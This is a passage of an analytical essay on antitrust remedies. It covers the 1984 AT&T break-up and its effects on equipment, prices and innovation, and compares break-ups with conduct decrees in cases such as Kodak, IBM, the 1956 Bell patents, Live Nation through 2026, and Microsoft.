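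In *Questions and Answers with the Three Major Figures of Divestiture*, Baxter, Judge Greene and Charles Brown, who had been AT&T's chairman, looked back on the settlement about five years after the break-up. Baxter recalled that AT&T's general counsel asked him in April 1981 what it would take to settle. When he said AT&T would have to spin off all its local companies, the lawyer laughed. But the trial went badly for AT&T, and Greene refused to dismiss the case after the government had presented its evidence. Congress was considering bills that Brown disliked, and government lawyers had drafted a conduct decree so intricate that AT&T called its two versions Quagmires I and II. Brown described the break-up as the "least worst" option. It would also free AT&T from a 1956 consent decree that kept it out of the computer business.

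The two sides announced their settlement on January 8, 1982. Neither Baxter nor Brown thought Greene would have ordered the same break-up after a trial. Both guessed he would have split up Western Electric instead, and Baxter thought he might also have separated a few "sacrificial" local companies from AT&T. AT&T's consent also let its own managers plan the division. Baxter considered this a major advantage because he thought they would do it much better than a court.

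### What the decree required

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982) gave AT&T six months to submit a plan and 18 months to carry it out. AT&T had to give its local companies enough staff, equipment and technical information to operate independently. The local companies also received any shared asset that they used more than AT&T did. AT&T then had to distribute the local companies' stock to its own shareholders and end Western Electric's standing supply contract with the local companies, and it could never buy those companies back.

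The decree did not specify how many companies should result, and under AT&T's plan, 22 local companies became seven regional ones on January 1, 1984 (Congressional Research Service, *Restructuring the U.S. Domestic Telephone Industry*, 1984). AT&T kept long-distance service, Western Electric and most of Bell Laboratories. The regional companies jointly owned Bellcore, a new research organization that took over the rest of the laboratories.

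The break-up was vertical, so each regional company still had a monopoly on local service in its territory. The decree therefore added several conduct rules.

The most important requirement was equal access, which meant that the regional companies had to offer every long-distance carrier connections equal in type, quality and price to AT&T's. They had to start by September 1984 and, if a carrier asked, offer equal access at nearly every local exchange by September 1986. Customers could choose a carrier once and make calls without entering an access code each time. A regional company could get an exemption for old or small exchanges only if it proved that the costs clearly outweighed the benefits. The regional companies also had to treat AT&T and its rivals equally when buying equipment, setting technical standards and planning new facilities.

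The decree confined the seven regional companies to local service, barring them from offering long-distance calls or information services and from manufacturing equipment. A regional company that owned both the local lines and a long-distance carrier would have had the same reason as AT&T to exclude rivals, so the bans were meant to keep that problem from recurring. A company could enter a banned market if it showed "no substantial possibility" that it could use its monopoly to impede competition there.

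Greene insisted on changes before he approved the settlement. He let the regional companies publish the Yellow Pages and sell telephones, but not make telephones. He also barred AT&T from electronic publishing over its own lines for at least seven years. His court kept the power to interpret, modify and enforce the decree.

### What happened to equipment, market shares and prices

Western Electric's share of the network equipment that the Bell companies bought fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986, according to a study by the economists Steven Olley and Ariel Pakes that Watzinger and Schnitzer cite. The number of companies making telephone and telegraph apparatus rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987, an increase of 56%. These changes fit the theory behind the break-up, since the local companies gained nothing by favoring Western Electric once they no longer shared an owner with it.

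Some of the new suppliers were foreign. The United States went from a $1.1 billion trade surplus in telecommunications equipment in 1978 to a $2.6 billion deficit in 1988. This hurt American manufacturers, but not the telephone companies that found better or cheaper equipment.

AT&T's share of long-distance carriers' revenue fell from 90% in 1984 to 68% in 1989 and 45% in 1997. The posted rates that Crandall reproduces, an AT&T daytime rate and a Sprint off-peak rate, fell in real terms until about 1990 and then leveled off. Discount plans make posted rates a poor guide to what people paid. Average revenue per minute kept falling slowly after 1990.

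The drop in long-distance prices overstates the benefit to consumers, because regulators were also moving costs onto local bills. Brown had predicted that local rates would rise by 8% to 10% a year for four or five years, and he said in the interviews that this was about what happened. Households that made many long-distance calls probably saved money overall, while those that made few may well have paid more. The change brought prices closer to costs, which economists generally consider a gain in efficiency, but competition wasn't responsible for all of it.

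The break-up also made telephone service more complicated. Brown said most residential and small-business customers had got expense, confusion and inconvenience rather than net benefits. Greene acknowledged the inconvenience and said the public hadn't been convinced that competition was worth it, though he believed it was. Baxter called the decree a wager that the gains from competition would exceed the savings lost by splitting an integrated company. Nobody had the data to calculate either amount in advance, but Baxter thought the gains had turned out to be larger. All three men were judging their own work.

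### What happened to innovation

The most rigorous evidence on the break-up concerns patents. Before 1984, many people feared the break-up would ruin Bell Laboratories, which had invented the transistor and the solar cell. Watzinger and Schnitzer tested whether innovation in telecommunications rose or fell overall.

They used the patent office's classification system, which sorts inventions into thousands of narrow technology groups. They counted a group as related to telecommunications if the Bell System had received at least five patents in it from 1965 to 1974, before most of the case took place. They treated these 232 groups as affected and used 6,144 other groups from the same 75 broader subclasses as controls. In the subclass for transmitting digital information, for example, data-switching networks were an affected group and equipment for sending Morse code was a control.

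The method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes in the two sets. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that yearly patents rose by 40 in the affected groups and by 25 in the controls. The method treats 25 of the 40 as patents that would have come anyway and attributes the other 15 to the break-up. This works only if the two sets would have followed the same trend without the break-up. Their trends were very similar from 1970 until 1982, when the settlement became public, and then started to diverge.

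From 1982 to 1990, US inventors filed 19.0% more patents a year in the affected technologies than the controls would predict (95% confidence interval 7.0% to 31.1%). That is about 1,065 extra patents a year, or 2.6% of all patents granted to US inventors. Companies outside the Bell System produced the increase, and most of it came from potential competitors of AT&T that already existed. Firms that had patented before accounted for 63% of it, and more than half came from firms already active in the same subclass.

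Bell's own patenting fell. To estimate how many patents Bell would have filed without the break-up, Watzinger and Schnitzer used a weighted average of IBM (49%), Kodak (40%) and General Electric (11%) that matched Bell's earlier patenting. Bell and its successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this benchmark, a drop of 24% relative to Bell's earlier average. But the number of their patents in the top 10% by citations for their field and year rose by about 16 a year relative to a similar benchmark.

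These estimates for Bell are less reliable than the main result because they depend on a few companies. IBM is an awkward benchmark, since the government dropped its case against IBM on the day it settled with AT&T. If that freed IBM to invent more, the comparison exaggerates Bell's decline. The benchmark for highly cited patents relies mostly on General Motors, DuPont and Kodak, which were in very different businesses. It is safer to conclude that Bell's important inventions didn't decline than that the break-up increased them. Spending figures also suggest there was no decline. Brown said AT&T's budget for Bell Laboratories had grown from about $2 billion at the break-up to $2.7 billion, with roughly the same share going to basic research.

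Inventors also tried a wider range of ideas. The number of narrow subgroups with at least one new patent rose by 7.0% in the affected technologies relative to the controls (1.2% to 12.8%), and new patents cited Bell's patents less often. The wording of new patents also seemed to become less similar to that of earlier ones, but this result wasn't statistically significant.

Watzinger and Schnitzer checked several other explanations:

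- **More patents without more invention.** Companies might have started patenting things they would previously have kept secret, especially after Congress created a new patent appeals court in 1982. But research spending at other telecommunications companies rose too, from about 4% of sales to about 6% in 1983. Average patent quality didn't fall.
- **The computer boom.** Software patents and looser rules for data services arrived at around the same time. Without software and data patents, the estimate is still 16.1% (2.4% to 29.8%).
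- **A poor definition of telecommunications.** Bell's scientists may have worked in fields that were about to take off for unrelated reasons. Defining the affected technologies by the patents of nine foreign telecommunications companies gave similar results, and the increase was concentrated in the technologies most central to the industry.
- **Different starting points.** The affected technologies began with more patents, so equal percentage growth would have added more patents to them than to the controls. A statistical method suited to percentage growth gave similar results.

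These checks make the result fairly convincing, but two problems remain. Foreign telephone companies worked on the same technologies as Bell, so using their patents can't rule out a worldwide boom in telecommunications. And if some inventors switched from the control technologies to the affected ones, the method would count part of that move as new innovation.

More importantly, the study measures the effect of the whole settlement. The same decree imposed equal access, the rules on buying equipment and the change in ownership, so patent counts can't show how much each one contributed.

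### Would an equal-access rule have been enough?

Crandall accepts that competition increased after 1984 but calls the break-up "overkill". In his view, the equal-access rule created the competition, and the FCC could have imposed that rule ten years earlier without splitting up AT&T. His evidence comes from Canada and the United Kingdom, which both opened long-distance service to competition without a break-up. Canada required equal access, but the United Kingdom did not.

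| Country | Break-up | Equal access | Rivals' share of long distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes, from 1984 | 10% in 1984, 35% in 1990 |
| Canada | No | Yes, soon after opening in 1992 | 35% in mid-1999 |
| United Kingdom | No | No | About 27% in 1998, after opening in 1985 |

Counting from the break-up in 1984, American entrants needed six years to reach a 35% share, about as long as Canadian entrants. Crandall argues that Canada did much better, but his figure of 16 years for the American entrants starts with MCI's entry in 1974, before equal access or the break-up. He also compares Canadian shares of minutes with American shares of revenue, which makes Canadian entrants look more successful if entrants charged less per minute than incumbents. Competition in Canada also began eight years after the break-up, with an American model to copy, and the entrants there included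 affiliates of AT&T and Sprint.

Even so, the comparison mostly supports Crandall. Without a break-up, Canada got roughly the same result as the United States, and by 1998 its carriers earned less per minute than American ones. He suggests this was because Canada's local companies could compete in long distance, while the decree kept the regional Bell companies out. If so, the bans that accompanied the break-up made American calls more expensive than they needed to be.

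Watzinger and Schnitzer reply that the FCC had already tried every conduct remedy available to it and that the break-up increased innovation beyond what those rules had achieved. This is true of the rules before 1982, but the FCC had never made the local companies give all carriers equal access. The failure of its earlier rules therefore doesn't show that equal access would also have failed.

The FCC might never have imposed and enforced such a rule. Crandall and Winston point out that the FCC was trying to block MCI when the Justice Department sued, and they conclude that the lawsuit overcame a regulator's anticompetitive policies rather than a monopolist's. That is a fair criticism of the FCC, but it also makes a simple rule a less realistic alternative to the break-up. Brown said AT&T had been working on equal access long before the settlement, and that the hardware and software took years.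 Baxter thought AT&T might have avoided a break-up by offering equal connections early, but that doing so would have run against its incentives.

A court could also have ordered equal access without breaking up AT&T. The two sides came closest to such a decree in two proposed settlements known as the Quagmires, which Brown said would have separated AT&T's departments and stopped Bell Laboratories from talking to Western Electric. Those terms were very different from the single rule Crandall has in mind.

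His argument is also mainly about long-distance calls. Equal access determines how a local company routes calls, not whose switches it buys. Crandall notes that the market for customers' own equipment, such as telephones, was already very competitive before 1984. But the shift away from Western Electric happened in the Bell companies' own purchases. A ban on discriminatory purchasing might have achieved some of that shift, but a court would have struggled to tell whether AT&T's local companies chose Western Electric for its quality or because they had the same owner.

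Equal access alone could therefore probably have opened long-distance service to competition, if a regulator had been willing to enforce it. The case for changing ownership is stronger in equipment, where favoritism was harder to detect.

### The burden of supervision

Baxter had hoped that after the break-up the court would largely withdraw and the FCC would soon deregulate AT&T. Instead, Greene's court supervised the industry for twelve years.

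Most of the work of administering the decree came from the bans on new businesses. Greene dealt with thirteen pending waiver requests in a single memorandum in 1984. The companies filed about 35 to 40 requests a year over the decree's first eight years, and by 1993 the average pending request was about four years old. In *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (Greene, 1987), the judge also ruled on motions to remove all the bans at once.

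Many of the disputes were about definitions, such as whether the ban on the regional companies manufacturing equipment also stopped them from designing it or writing its software. Each new technology made the restrictions harder to apply. The companies couldn't carry calls beyond their local areas, for example, but an internet user might connect to a server across town one minute and across the country the next.

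Baxter and Greene disagreed about who was to blame for the companies' repeated requests for exceptions to the bans. Baxter said that Greene's exceptions for telephones and the Yellow Pages had encouraged the companies to keep asking for more, in a game of "Mother, may I?" If the companies had believed the bans were permanent, he argued, they would have focused on giving other firms good access to their networks. Greene replied that they would have filed just as many requests, and that a court has to rule on the motions it receives. Greene's explanation seems more plausible, because the bans kept rich companies out of growing markets and the decree that Baxter negotiated let them ask the court for changes at any time.

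The supervision was expensive, but it isn't clear that a conduct decree would have required less of it. A court supervising an undivided AT&T would have had to police the same connections while AT&T still had a reason to obstruct them. Rules were still needed after the break-up, but the companies running the local networks no longer profited from breaking the most important rule.

### The end of the decree and the return of large companies

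Congress replaced the decree with the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The Act let the regional companies enter long-distance service, state by state, once they met conditions that included sharing their networks with new local rivals. Nearly five years later, only two companies had qualified, each in a single state.

The regional companies also started buying each other. SBC, originally Southwestern Bell, bought Pacific Telesis in 1997 and Ameritech in 1999. In 2005 it bought AT&T and took its name, and it added BellSouth the following year. Within about 23 years of the break-up, four of the seven regional companies and their former parent were one firm again. Bell Atlantic merged with NYNEX in 1997 and with GTE, a large independent telephone company, in 2000. The combined company, Verizon, bought MCI in 2006. The seventh regional company, US West, became part of Qwest in 2000.

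These mergers don't show that the break-up failed. AT&T's control of local lines had mattered because customers had no other way to make a call, but they were now gaining alternatives. US wireless subscriptions rose from 44 million in 1996 to 233 million in 2006 (Crandall 2023, *Towards a More Vigorous Antitrust Policy?*), and cable companies had started to offer telephone service. The new AT&T also didn't regain the old equipment monopoly, because the old AT&T had voluntarily spun off its manufacturing business in the 1990s.

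But the mergers did undo some of the benefits. Baxter had valued having seven companies that regulators could compare with one another, and soon there were only three. Neighboring companies that might have entered each other's territories also merged. A break-up evidently needs continuing merger control to last. The decree stopped AT&T from buying back the local companies, but it did not stop those companies from combining with one another.

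### How far the case applies to platforms

The AT&T break-up is a useful precedent for a platform that controls a bottleneck and uses it to exclude rivals from a neighboring market. Watzinger and Schnitzer leave open whether today's platforms have a bottleneck like local telephone lines. They suggest that authorities also check for capable potential rivals, for example by looking for companies that patent in the same technologies but don't yet compete in the same market. Telecommunications had such companies, and without them the break-up would probably have done less for innovation.

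The case is much less useful when the bottleneck itself is the problem. Splitting AT&T did not create competition in local service, which remained a monopoly until new technology arrived. Separating a search engine from its owner's other products could likewise make competition in those products fairer, but it wouldn't create a rival search engine.

Equal treatment is also easier to define for telephone calls than for search results or product listings. Engineers can check whether two carriers' calls go through equally often and sound equally clear. A platform has to show results in some order, and it can usually give a plausible reason for putting its own product first. Crandall's argument that equal access makes a break-up unnecessary depends on a rule that outsiders can verify, so it is weaker for platforms than for telephones.

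He raises a different objection in his 2023 paper, which opposes requiring platforms to connect with rivals. Someone would have to set the price of access and decide whether a platform may redesign its product when the change forces other companies to rewrite their software. A vertical break-up wouldn't avoid these questions, since the separated companies would still need to connect. It would also require drawing a boundary between them, which AT&T largely had already because its 22 local subsidiaries had their own names, territories and regulators.

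## Have orders to change conduct worked better?

Conduct remedies have a mixed record too. The broadest review found no clear benefit to consumers in any of ten prominent cases. But a later, more rigorous study of one of those decrees, which made AT&T license its patents for free, found that it led to more innovation.

### A review of ten decrees

Crandall and Elzinga (2002), in *Injunctive Relief in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases*, chose ten of the 172 civil cases that Crandall had classified as ending in conduct remedies. They picked cases in which the government had tried to change a substantial part of the economy and for which they could find data, and left out the many orders that simply banned a cartel. Both had consulted for Microsoft, whose conduct settlement was then before a court.

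They reasoned that if a decree had helped consumers, prices or output should show it. They compared trends before and after each decree, and in some cases ran regressions to control for other influences, such as the price of crude oil in the gasoline case. They also checked how several defendants' share prices moved. They wanted to subtract the cost of enforcement and compliance from any gains, but the government and the defendants generally don't report those costs.

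They concluded that some of the decrees had no effect beyond the cost of litigation and compliance, and that others probably hurt consumers.

| Defendant | Suit filed | Market | Why the decree didn't help, according to Crandall and Elzinga |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Shoe Machinery | 1947 | Shoe machines | The market was too small for more producers |
| Standard Oil of California | 1947 | Gasoline | The banned contracts were efficient, and refiners opened their own stations instead |
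| AT&T | 1949 | Telephone equipment | Regulators controlled the industry, and the decree kept AT&T out of computers |
| IBM | 1952 | Tabulating machines and cards | Computers were replacing the machines |
| United Fruit | 1954 | Bananas | Ecuador's exports had already weakened the company |
| Kodak | 1954 | Film and photofinishing | The decree left Kodak's position in film alone |
| Safeway | 1955 | Groceries | The decree discouraged price cuts |
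| General Motors | 1956 | Buses | The market was too small for more producers |
| Jerrold Electronics | 1957 | Cable television equipment | The decree largely kept Jerrold from running cable systems |
| Blue Chip Stamp | 1963 | Trading stamps | There was no monopoly, and stamps were going out of fashion |

This evidence against conduct remedies is weaker than it looks because some of these firms weren't monopolists. Safeway had about 5% of US grocery sales, and Standard Oil of California sold 23% of the gasoline in seven western states. Breaking them up probably wouldn't have helped consumers either, so these cases are mostly evidence against the decision to sue.

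Several of the decrees changed ownership as well as conduct. United Fruit had to set up a new competitor with enough land and ships to supply nine million stems of bananas a year. Blue Chip's owners had to give up 55% of the company. Crandall's earlier paper lists the IBM decree as a divestiture, so that decree is counted as a failure of both divestiture and conduct remedies.

That earlier paper applied similar tests to break-ups and was just as negative about them. Together, the two papers make a case for doubting antitrust remedies in general, without favoring either kind.

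### Kodak: a new market for labs, the same monopoly in film

Kodak sold about 84% of the amateur film in the United States in the mid-1950s. The price of its color film included developing and printing by Kodak, so independent labs had nothing to offer customers who had already paid. Kodak also refused to sell the labs the paper and chemicals they needed. The Justice Department sued in December 1954, seeking to make Kodak sell its nine processing plants, but quickly settled for less.

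The consent decree made Kodak charge for film and finishing separately and license its finishing patents at reasonable royalties. Kodak also had to supply independent labs with materials and manuals, let them visit its plants, and send technicians to those that asked. If Kodak still had more than half of the country's capacity for processing its color film after seven years, it would have to sell some plants.

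The Kodak decree quickly opened color finishing to competition. Kodak's share of that market fell from 96% in 1954 to 69% in 1956 and 29% in 1961, so the court didn't order a sale. The number of independent labs grew from 458 in 1961 to 2,177 in 1977. But Kodak's share of film sales was 86% in 1976, slightly higher than in 1955.

Crandall and Elzinga argue that Kodak could keep its monopoly profit by charging more for film. Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers will pay $6 for a roll of film and its prints. The film costs $1 to make and $2 to finish, so Kodak earns $3 by selling the two together. After the decree, competition drives the price of finishing down to $2, so Kodak can charge $4 for the film alone. Customers still pay $6 and Kodak still earns $3. This assumes that every roll needs the same amount of finishing and that the labs can't start making film themselves.

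The available data fit this explanation. Kodak's inflation-adjusted sales and operating profits kept growing after 1954, with no statistically significant change in trend. The gap between its prices and its costs widened. Its shares lagged the market by 1.6% in the first month after the decree but were 7.1% ahead after six months.

But the official consumer price series for film and developing start only in 1959, when Kodak's share of finishing had already dropped to 38%, so Crandall and Elzinga's consumer data would not show a fall in prices in the first few years. Their wholesale series goes back further and rose 13% after inflation from 1954 to 1964, but it covers photographic supplies in general. Prices also don't measure convenience. The government had complained that customers were missing out on faster local processing, and with two thousand labs, many of them presumably got it.

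Selling Kodak's nine plants would also have targeted the wrong market. It would have created new photofinishing companies but left Kodak with its film monopoly, which it could have exploited in the same way. The choice of market mattered more here than the choice between a structural and a conduct remedy.

### IBM: rules for a machine on its way out

In the early 1950s, IBM dominated the market for tabulating machines, which processed data stored on punched cards. It leased the machines but wouldn't sell them, and it tied repair service and cards to the leases. The government put IBM's share of the card market at 90%.

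The 1956 consent decree required IBM to offer its machines for sale at prices reasonably related to its lease rates. Leases could last no more than a year, and IBM could no longer tie service or cards to them. It had to license its patents at reasonable royalties and run its data-processing service through a separate subsidiary. If it still had more than half of the card market in 1962, it would have to sell some of its card-making capacity. Its share that year was 53%, so in 1963 it sold presses that could make about 3% of the industry's output.

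By then computers were rapidly replacing tabulating machines. The decree also covered computers, because IBM had started to lease them on similar terms, but it didn't stop IBM from taking over that market. IBM had offered its first commercial computer in 1953, two years after Remington Rand introduced the Univac. Its share of installed computers rose steadily after 1955, and the companies that entered after the decree failed to make lasting profits. Crandall and Elzinga found no evidence that these companies forced IBM's prices down, though they acknowledge that such evidence would be hard to find when computers were improving so fast.

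The decrees against IBM and United Shoe Machinery had very similar terms, yet United lost market share while IBM's share of computers rose. One likely reason is that a used shoe machine was a reasonable substitute for a new one, whereas a used computer was soon obsolete. The leases may also have mattered less to IBM's success in computers than in tabulating machines.

The decrees may also have given both United and IBM a reason to raise prices. The economist Don Waldman found that the average lease price of United's machines rose between 1954 and 1963, and that IBM's card prices rose after its decree. He thinks both companies raised prices partly to attract competitors. IBM needed a smaller share of the card market to avoid a forced sale, and United knew that a court would review its decree after ten years. The economist William Baldwin thinks IBM's decree made card prices more competitive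 from 1959 to 1966, but Crandall and Elzinga reply that the price of paperboard fell in the same years. If Waldman is right, market share is a poor target for a decree, since a firm can lower its share by overcharging its customers.

### The Bell patents

The strongest evidence for a conduct remedy comes from an AT&T case that began 25 years before the suit that broke up the company. In 1949 the Justice Department asked a court to separate AT&T from Western Electric and split Western Electric into three. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Laboratories for military research, lobbied hard to keep the Bell System whole. In January 1956 the Justice Department and AT&T settled for a conduct decree. Its main terms required Bell to license all its existing patents free of charge and stay out of every business except telecommunications.

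Crandall and Elzinga think the second term may have hurt consumers. Without it, AT&T might have used the transistor and, later, the Unix operating system, both from Bell Laboratories, to become a serious competitor to IBM in computers. They acknowledge that nobody can know whether it would have. They also didn't measure what other companies did with the free patents.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, found a lasting increase in innovation outside telecommunications after the decree, which freed 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired US patents. Inventors who build on a patent have to cite it even if the license is free, so citations by other companies give a rough count of the inventions that followed. A working paper with the same title (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) describes this method in detail.

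To estimate how many citations the Bell patents would have received without the decree, the researchers matched each one with patents from other owners that had the same publication year, technology class and number of citations up to 1949. They used only Bell patents published before the government sued, in case the suit changed what Bell chose to patent. This gave them 4,533 Bell patents and 70,180 controls. From 1949 to 1954, citations to the two groups followed almost the same path.

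Citations to the Bell patents then pulled ahead. The working paper estimates the increase at 17% over the first five years, or around 1,000 extra citations. The gap closed around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired, as one would expect if free licensing had caused the gap. *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), the American Economic Association's summary of the published study, gives a rough estimate of up to $5.8 billion for the value of the extra patents.

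Start-ups and individual inventors accounted for most of the increase. Their citations to Bell patents rose by 32%, compared with about 6% for large, older companies. Before the decree, Bell charged royalties of only 1% to 6% of a product's net sales price, so the fees alone probably didn't hold small companies back. But companies also had to negotiate a license with Bell, and large firms are usually better at striking such deals.

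The study also includes a useful check. If Bell's fields had simply become more popular, everyone should have cited its patents more. But companies that gained nothing from the decree didn't. (General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, for instance, already exchanged licenses with Bell, and the free licensing didn't apply to them.)

About 42% of the patents were mainly useful in telecommunications, the industry the government had sued over. Watzinger and colleagues found no increase there. A company could now copy Bell's telephone designs for free, but it had almost nobody to sell telephones to because Bell's local companies remained closed to outside suppliers. In other industries, a company that used Bell's patents could sell to customers Bell didn't control.

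The result suggests that a conduct remedy can work if it removes the main obstacle to rivals. Kodak's decree did this in photofinishing by giving labs both the technology and the chance to win customers. The Bell decree did so in electronics but not in telephones, where lack of access to patents was only one of the obstacles.

Free licensing may not have caused the whole increase outside telecommunications. The ban on entering other businesses also assured start-ups that Bell would never compete with them, which may have encouraged them to build on its work. Bell's own follow-on inventions declined, though by less than other companies' rose. And a study of citations can't account for the computers that AT&T might have built without the ban. Still, this is far better evidence than a comparison of prices before and after a decree, and it makes Crandall and Elzinga's verdict on the AT&T case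 look too harsh.

The two AT&T decrees also come closest to testing different remedies on the same firm. Free patent licensing had no measurable benefit for telecommunications in the years after 1956, whereas patenting in the industry rose after the 1984 break-up. The comparison is imperfect because the later decree also imposed conduct rules that the government didn't obtain in 1956. It shows that free licensing was too weak a remedy for telephones, but stronger conduct rules might have done better.

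### Live Nation and Ticketmaster

In January 2010, the Justice Department allowed Live Nation, the largest US concert promoter, to merge with Ticketmaster, the largest ticket seller. This was a merger settlement rather than a remedy for monopolization, but it involved the same choice between changing the companies' structure and regulating their conduct. The companies agreed to sell a smaller ticketing business, Paciolan, and to license Ticketmaster's software to AEG, a rival promoter. The most important term barred Live Nation for ten years from retaliating against concert venues that chose another ticket seller, for example by taking its shows elsewhere.

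This last rule was meant to stop Live Nation from using its concerts to sell Ticketmaster's services. But it is very hard to enforce, because a promoter can have many legitimate reasons to choose one venue over another, and a venue that depends on the promoter's concerts may not want to complain. The promoter may not need to make a threat if the venue already fears losing shows.

In December 2019, the department alleged that Live Nation had repeatedly broken the rule by threatening venues and in some cases retaliating against them. Live Nation settled without admitting any violation. The new terms extended the decree by five and a half years, appointed an independent monitor and set a penalty of $1 million per violation. The economist John Kwoka, writing in *Remedies* (2020), a collection of articles from the CPI Antitrust Chronicle, uses the amended decree as one of three examples of how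 little the agencies had learned about the weaknesses of conduct remedies.

In May 2024 the department and a group of states sued Live Nation for monopolization and asked for a break-up. The trial began in March 2026, but after a week the department agreed to a settlement that would leave Ticketmaster with Live Nation. Houghton (2026), in *Live Nation Legal Tracker*, sets out the main terms:

- The rule against retaliation would last another eight years.
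- Ticketmaster's service fees at amphitheaters that Live Nation owns couldn't exceed 15%.
- New exclusive ticketing contracts could last no more than four years.
- Outside promoters could sell up to half of their tickets through rival platforms.
- Live Nation would divest 13 venues and set up a $280 million fund for the states' claims.

Most of the states continued the case without the Justice Department and won. On April 15, 2026, a jury unanimously found that Ticketmaster had illegally monopolized ticketing for major concert venues. It also found that Live Nation had monopolized large amphitheaters and had forced artists who wanted to play there to use its promotion services. The jury put the average overcharge at $1.72 per ticket, which the law automatically triples to $5.16.

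The Live Nation case was still unresolved in late November 2026. Judge Arun Subramanian had yet to decide whether the federal settlement was in the public interest. The state attorneys general were urging him to look closely at the negotiations, because Live Nation had disclosed in October that its chief executive spoke to President Trump in February, shortly before the deal. The judge also had to rule on Live Nation's requests to overturn the verdict or hold a new trial. If the verdict stands, he will hear the states' case for a break-up as early as February 2027, and appeals could last into 2028.

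Law360's *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner* reports that the Justice Department told the judge its settlement would free artists and venues much sooner than anything the states could win. This is the department's best argument, and a serious one given how long earlier break-ups took. AEG replied that the settlement would barely change the market. It estimated that Ticketmaster would keep about 6,500 of the 7,500 events held at major venues each year, and that only about 170 more would open up to rivals, according to ArtistDirect's *AEG and Promoter Louis Messina Urge Judge to Reject DOJ Settlement* (2026). AEG competes with Live Nation, so it has an interest in a tougher remedy. But it also objects that rivals would have to connect to Ticketmaster's own system to sell those tickets, which would leave them dependent on a competitor.

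Some of the new terms are much easier to check than the old rule. Anyone can see how long a contract lasts or how high a fee is. But the fee cap has the same potential weakness as the Kodak decree, because Live Nation could offset lower fees at its amphitheaters by raising the base ticket price.

The 2010 decree didn't keep ticketing competitive, even after the government added a monitor and fines. SeatGeek, a rival ticket seller, said it had offered venues "retaliation insurance" because they were so worried about losing Live Nation's shows. But the verdict doesn't prove that the decree had no effect, since nobody knows how Live Nation would have behaved without it, and part of the verdict concerns practices that the rule against retaliation didn't cover.

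### What the better decrees have in common

The Bell and United Shoe decrees both permanently moved something valuable out of the monopolist's control. Bell's patents were licensed for free, and licensees needed very little help from Bell because the patents were already public, the decree covered a fixed set of them, and there was no royalty to negotiate. Under the United Shoe decree, shoe factories bought about 53,000 machines that they had previously leased, and United couldn't stop them from reselling those machines later.

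Kodak's decree required more cooperation, including technical advice and a continuing supply of materials. It probably worked in photofinishing because Kodak had reasons to comply. More labs meant more places to develop Kodak film, and Kodak would have lost some of its plants if it had missed the target. Live Nation had the opposite incentive, because Ticketmaster lost business whenever a venue switched to another ticket seller.

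Conduct orders also work better when they are clearly worded. Safeway's decree banned "unreasonably low" prices that were likely to eliminate a competitor, but such prices are hard to tell apart from ordinary price competition. The decree lasted until 1983, when the Justice Department admitted that some of the practices it banned could be "legitimate and desirable methods of competition".

These lessons come from a handful of cases. A rule can be clear and easy to check without achieving much. Anyone could verify whether IBM offered its computers for sale, but IBM still came to dominate the market. One-off orders are also harder to design for products that keep changing. A decree about software, like the one against Microsoft, has to cover versions that nobody has written yet, whereas a list of existing patents stays the same after the judge signs the order.

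## What happened when rules replaced the break-up of Microsoft?

In June 2000 a federal judge ordered Microsoft to split into two companies. An appeals court threw out the order a year later, and from November 2002 until May 2011 Microsoft operated under a conduct decree instead. Competition in software grew a great deal in those years, but it is hard to tell how much the decree contributed.

### How Microsoft protected Windows

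Microsoft's monopoly was in operating systems for personal computers with Intel-compatible processors. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement*, which explained the later settlement to the public, attributed the monopoly's durability to an "applications barrier to entry". People wanted an operating system with plenty of programs, and developers wanted to write for one with plenty of users. A new operating system, even a better one, would have started without the programs and users that Windows already had.

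Middleware offered a way around this barrier. It runs on top of an operating system and lets other programs run on top of it, so a program written for the middleware can work on any operating system that the middleware supports. In the mid-1990s two products had this potential. Netscape's Navigator went on sale in December 1994 and became the leading web browser within months. Sun Microsystems' Java let developers write programs that they could move between operating systems fairly easily. Netscape planned to include Java software with every copy of Navigator.

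Microsoft acted before either product had become a real alternative to Windows. In June 1995 it proposed that Netscape stop developing Navigator as a platform for Windows 95 programs. When Netscape refused, Microsoft held back technical information that Navigator needed, and Netscape missed most of that year's holiday season. Microsoft then closed off the two best ways to reach users, PC makers and internet access providers. It refused to let PC makers remove its Internet Explorer browser, and it gave internet providers a place on the Windows desktop if they limited their promotion of Navigator. By January 1998, according to a Microsoft executive, Navigator shipped through only 4 of 60 PC-maker channels. Microsoft also threatened to cancel the Macintosh version of Office unless Apple made Internet Explorer its default browser, and it misled software developers about Java.

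The government had already tried a conduct decree, which settled its 1994 lawsuit over Microsoft's licensing terms. It later accused the company of breaking that settlement by bundling Internet Explorer with Windows 95, but an appeals court disagreed. The Justice Department and a group of states filed the new, broader case in May 1998.

### The order to split the company

Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson's order would have given Windows to one company and everything else, including Office and Internet Explorer, to another. The order, reproduced in Scoop's *Final Judgement* (2000), would also have barred the two companies from merging or selling each other's products, with limited exceptions.

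The split aimed to weaken the applications barrier. Microsoft could threaten to cancel Office for the Macintosh because it cared more about protecting Windows than about losing Office sales. An independent owner of Office would have wanted to sell it to users of any operating system. The same company would also have owned Internet Explorer, and could have turned the browser into the kind of platform Navigator had threatened to become.

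But the split would not have removed the motive for the violation. Microsoft had attacked Navigator mainly to protect Windows, not to profit from its own browser, and a separate Windows company would have had the same reason to attack middleware. The order therefore also included temporary conduct rules.

Jackson's own explanation took up only four paragraphs. He said that Microsoft still denied breaking the law, that it continued to do business as before, and that it had proved untrustworthy in the past. He added that the government had won and so had some right to the remedy it preferred. These are reasons to doubt that Microsoft would follow rules, but they don't explain how two companies would produce more competition than one.

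Microsoft offered 23 witnesses to testify against the split. One was Crandall, whose review of past break-ups had found little benefit. Another was the economist Richard Schmalensee, who predicted that the price of Windows would triple, presumably because a company that also sells Office has a reason to keep Windows cheap. Jackson declined to hear them because he considered predictions unreliable and thought only experience could settle the dispute.

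### Why the appeals court vacated it

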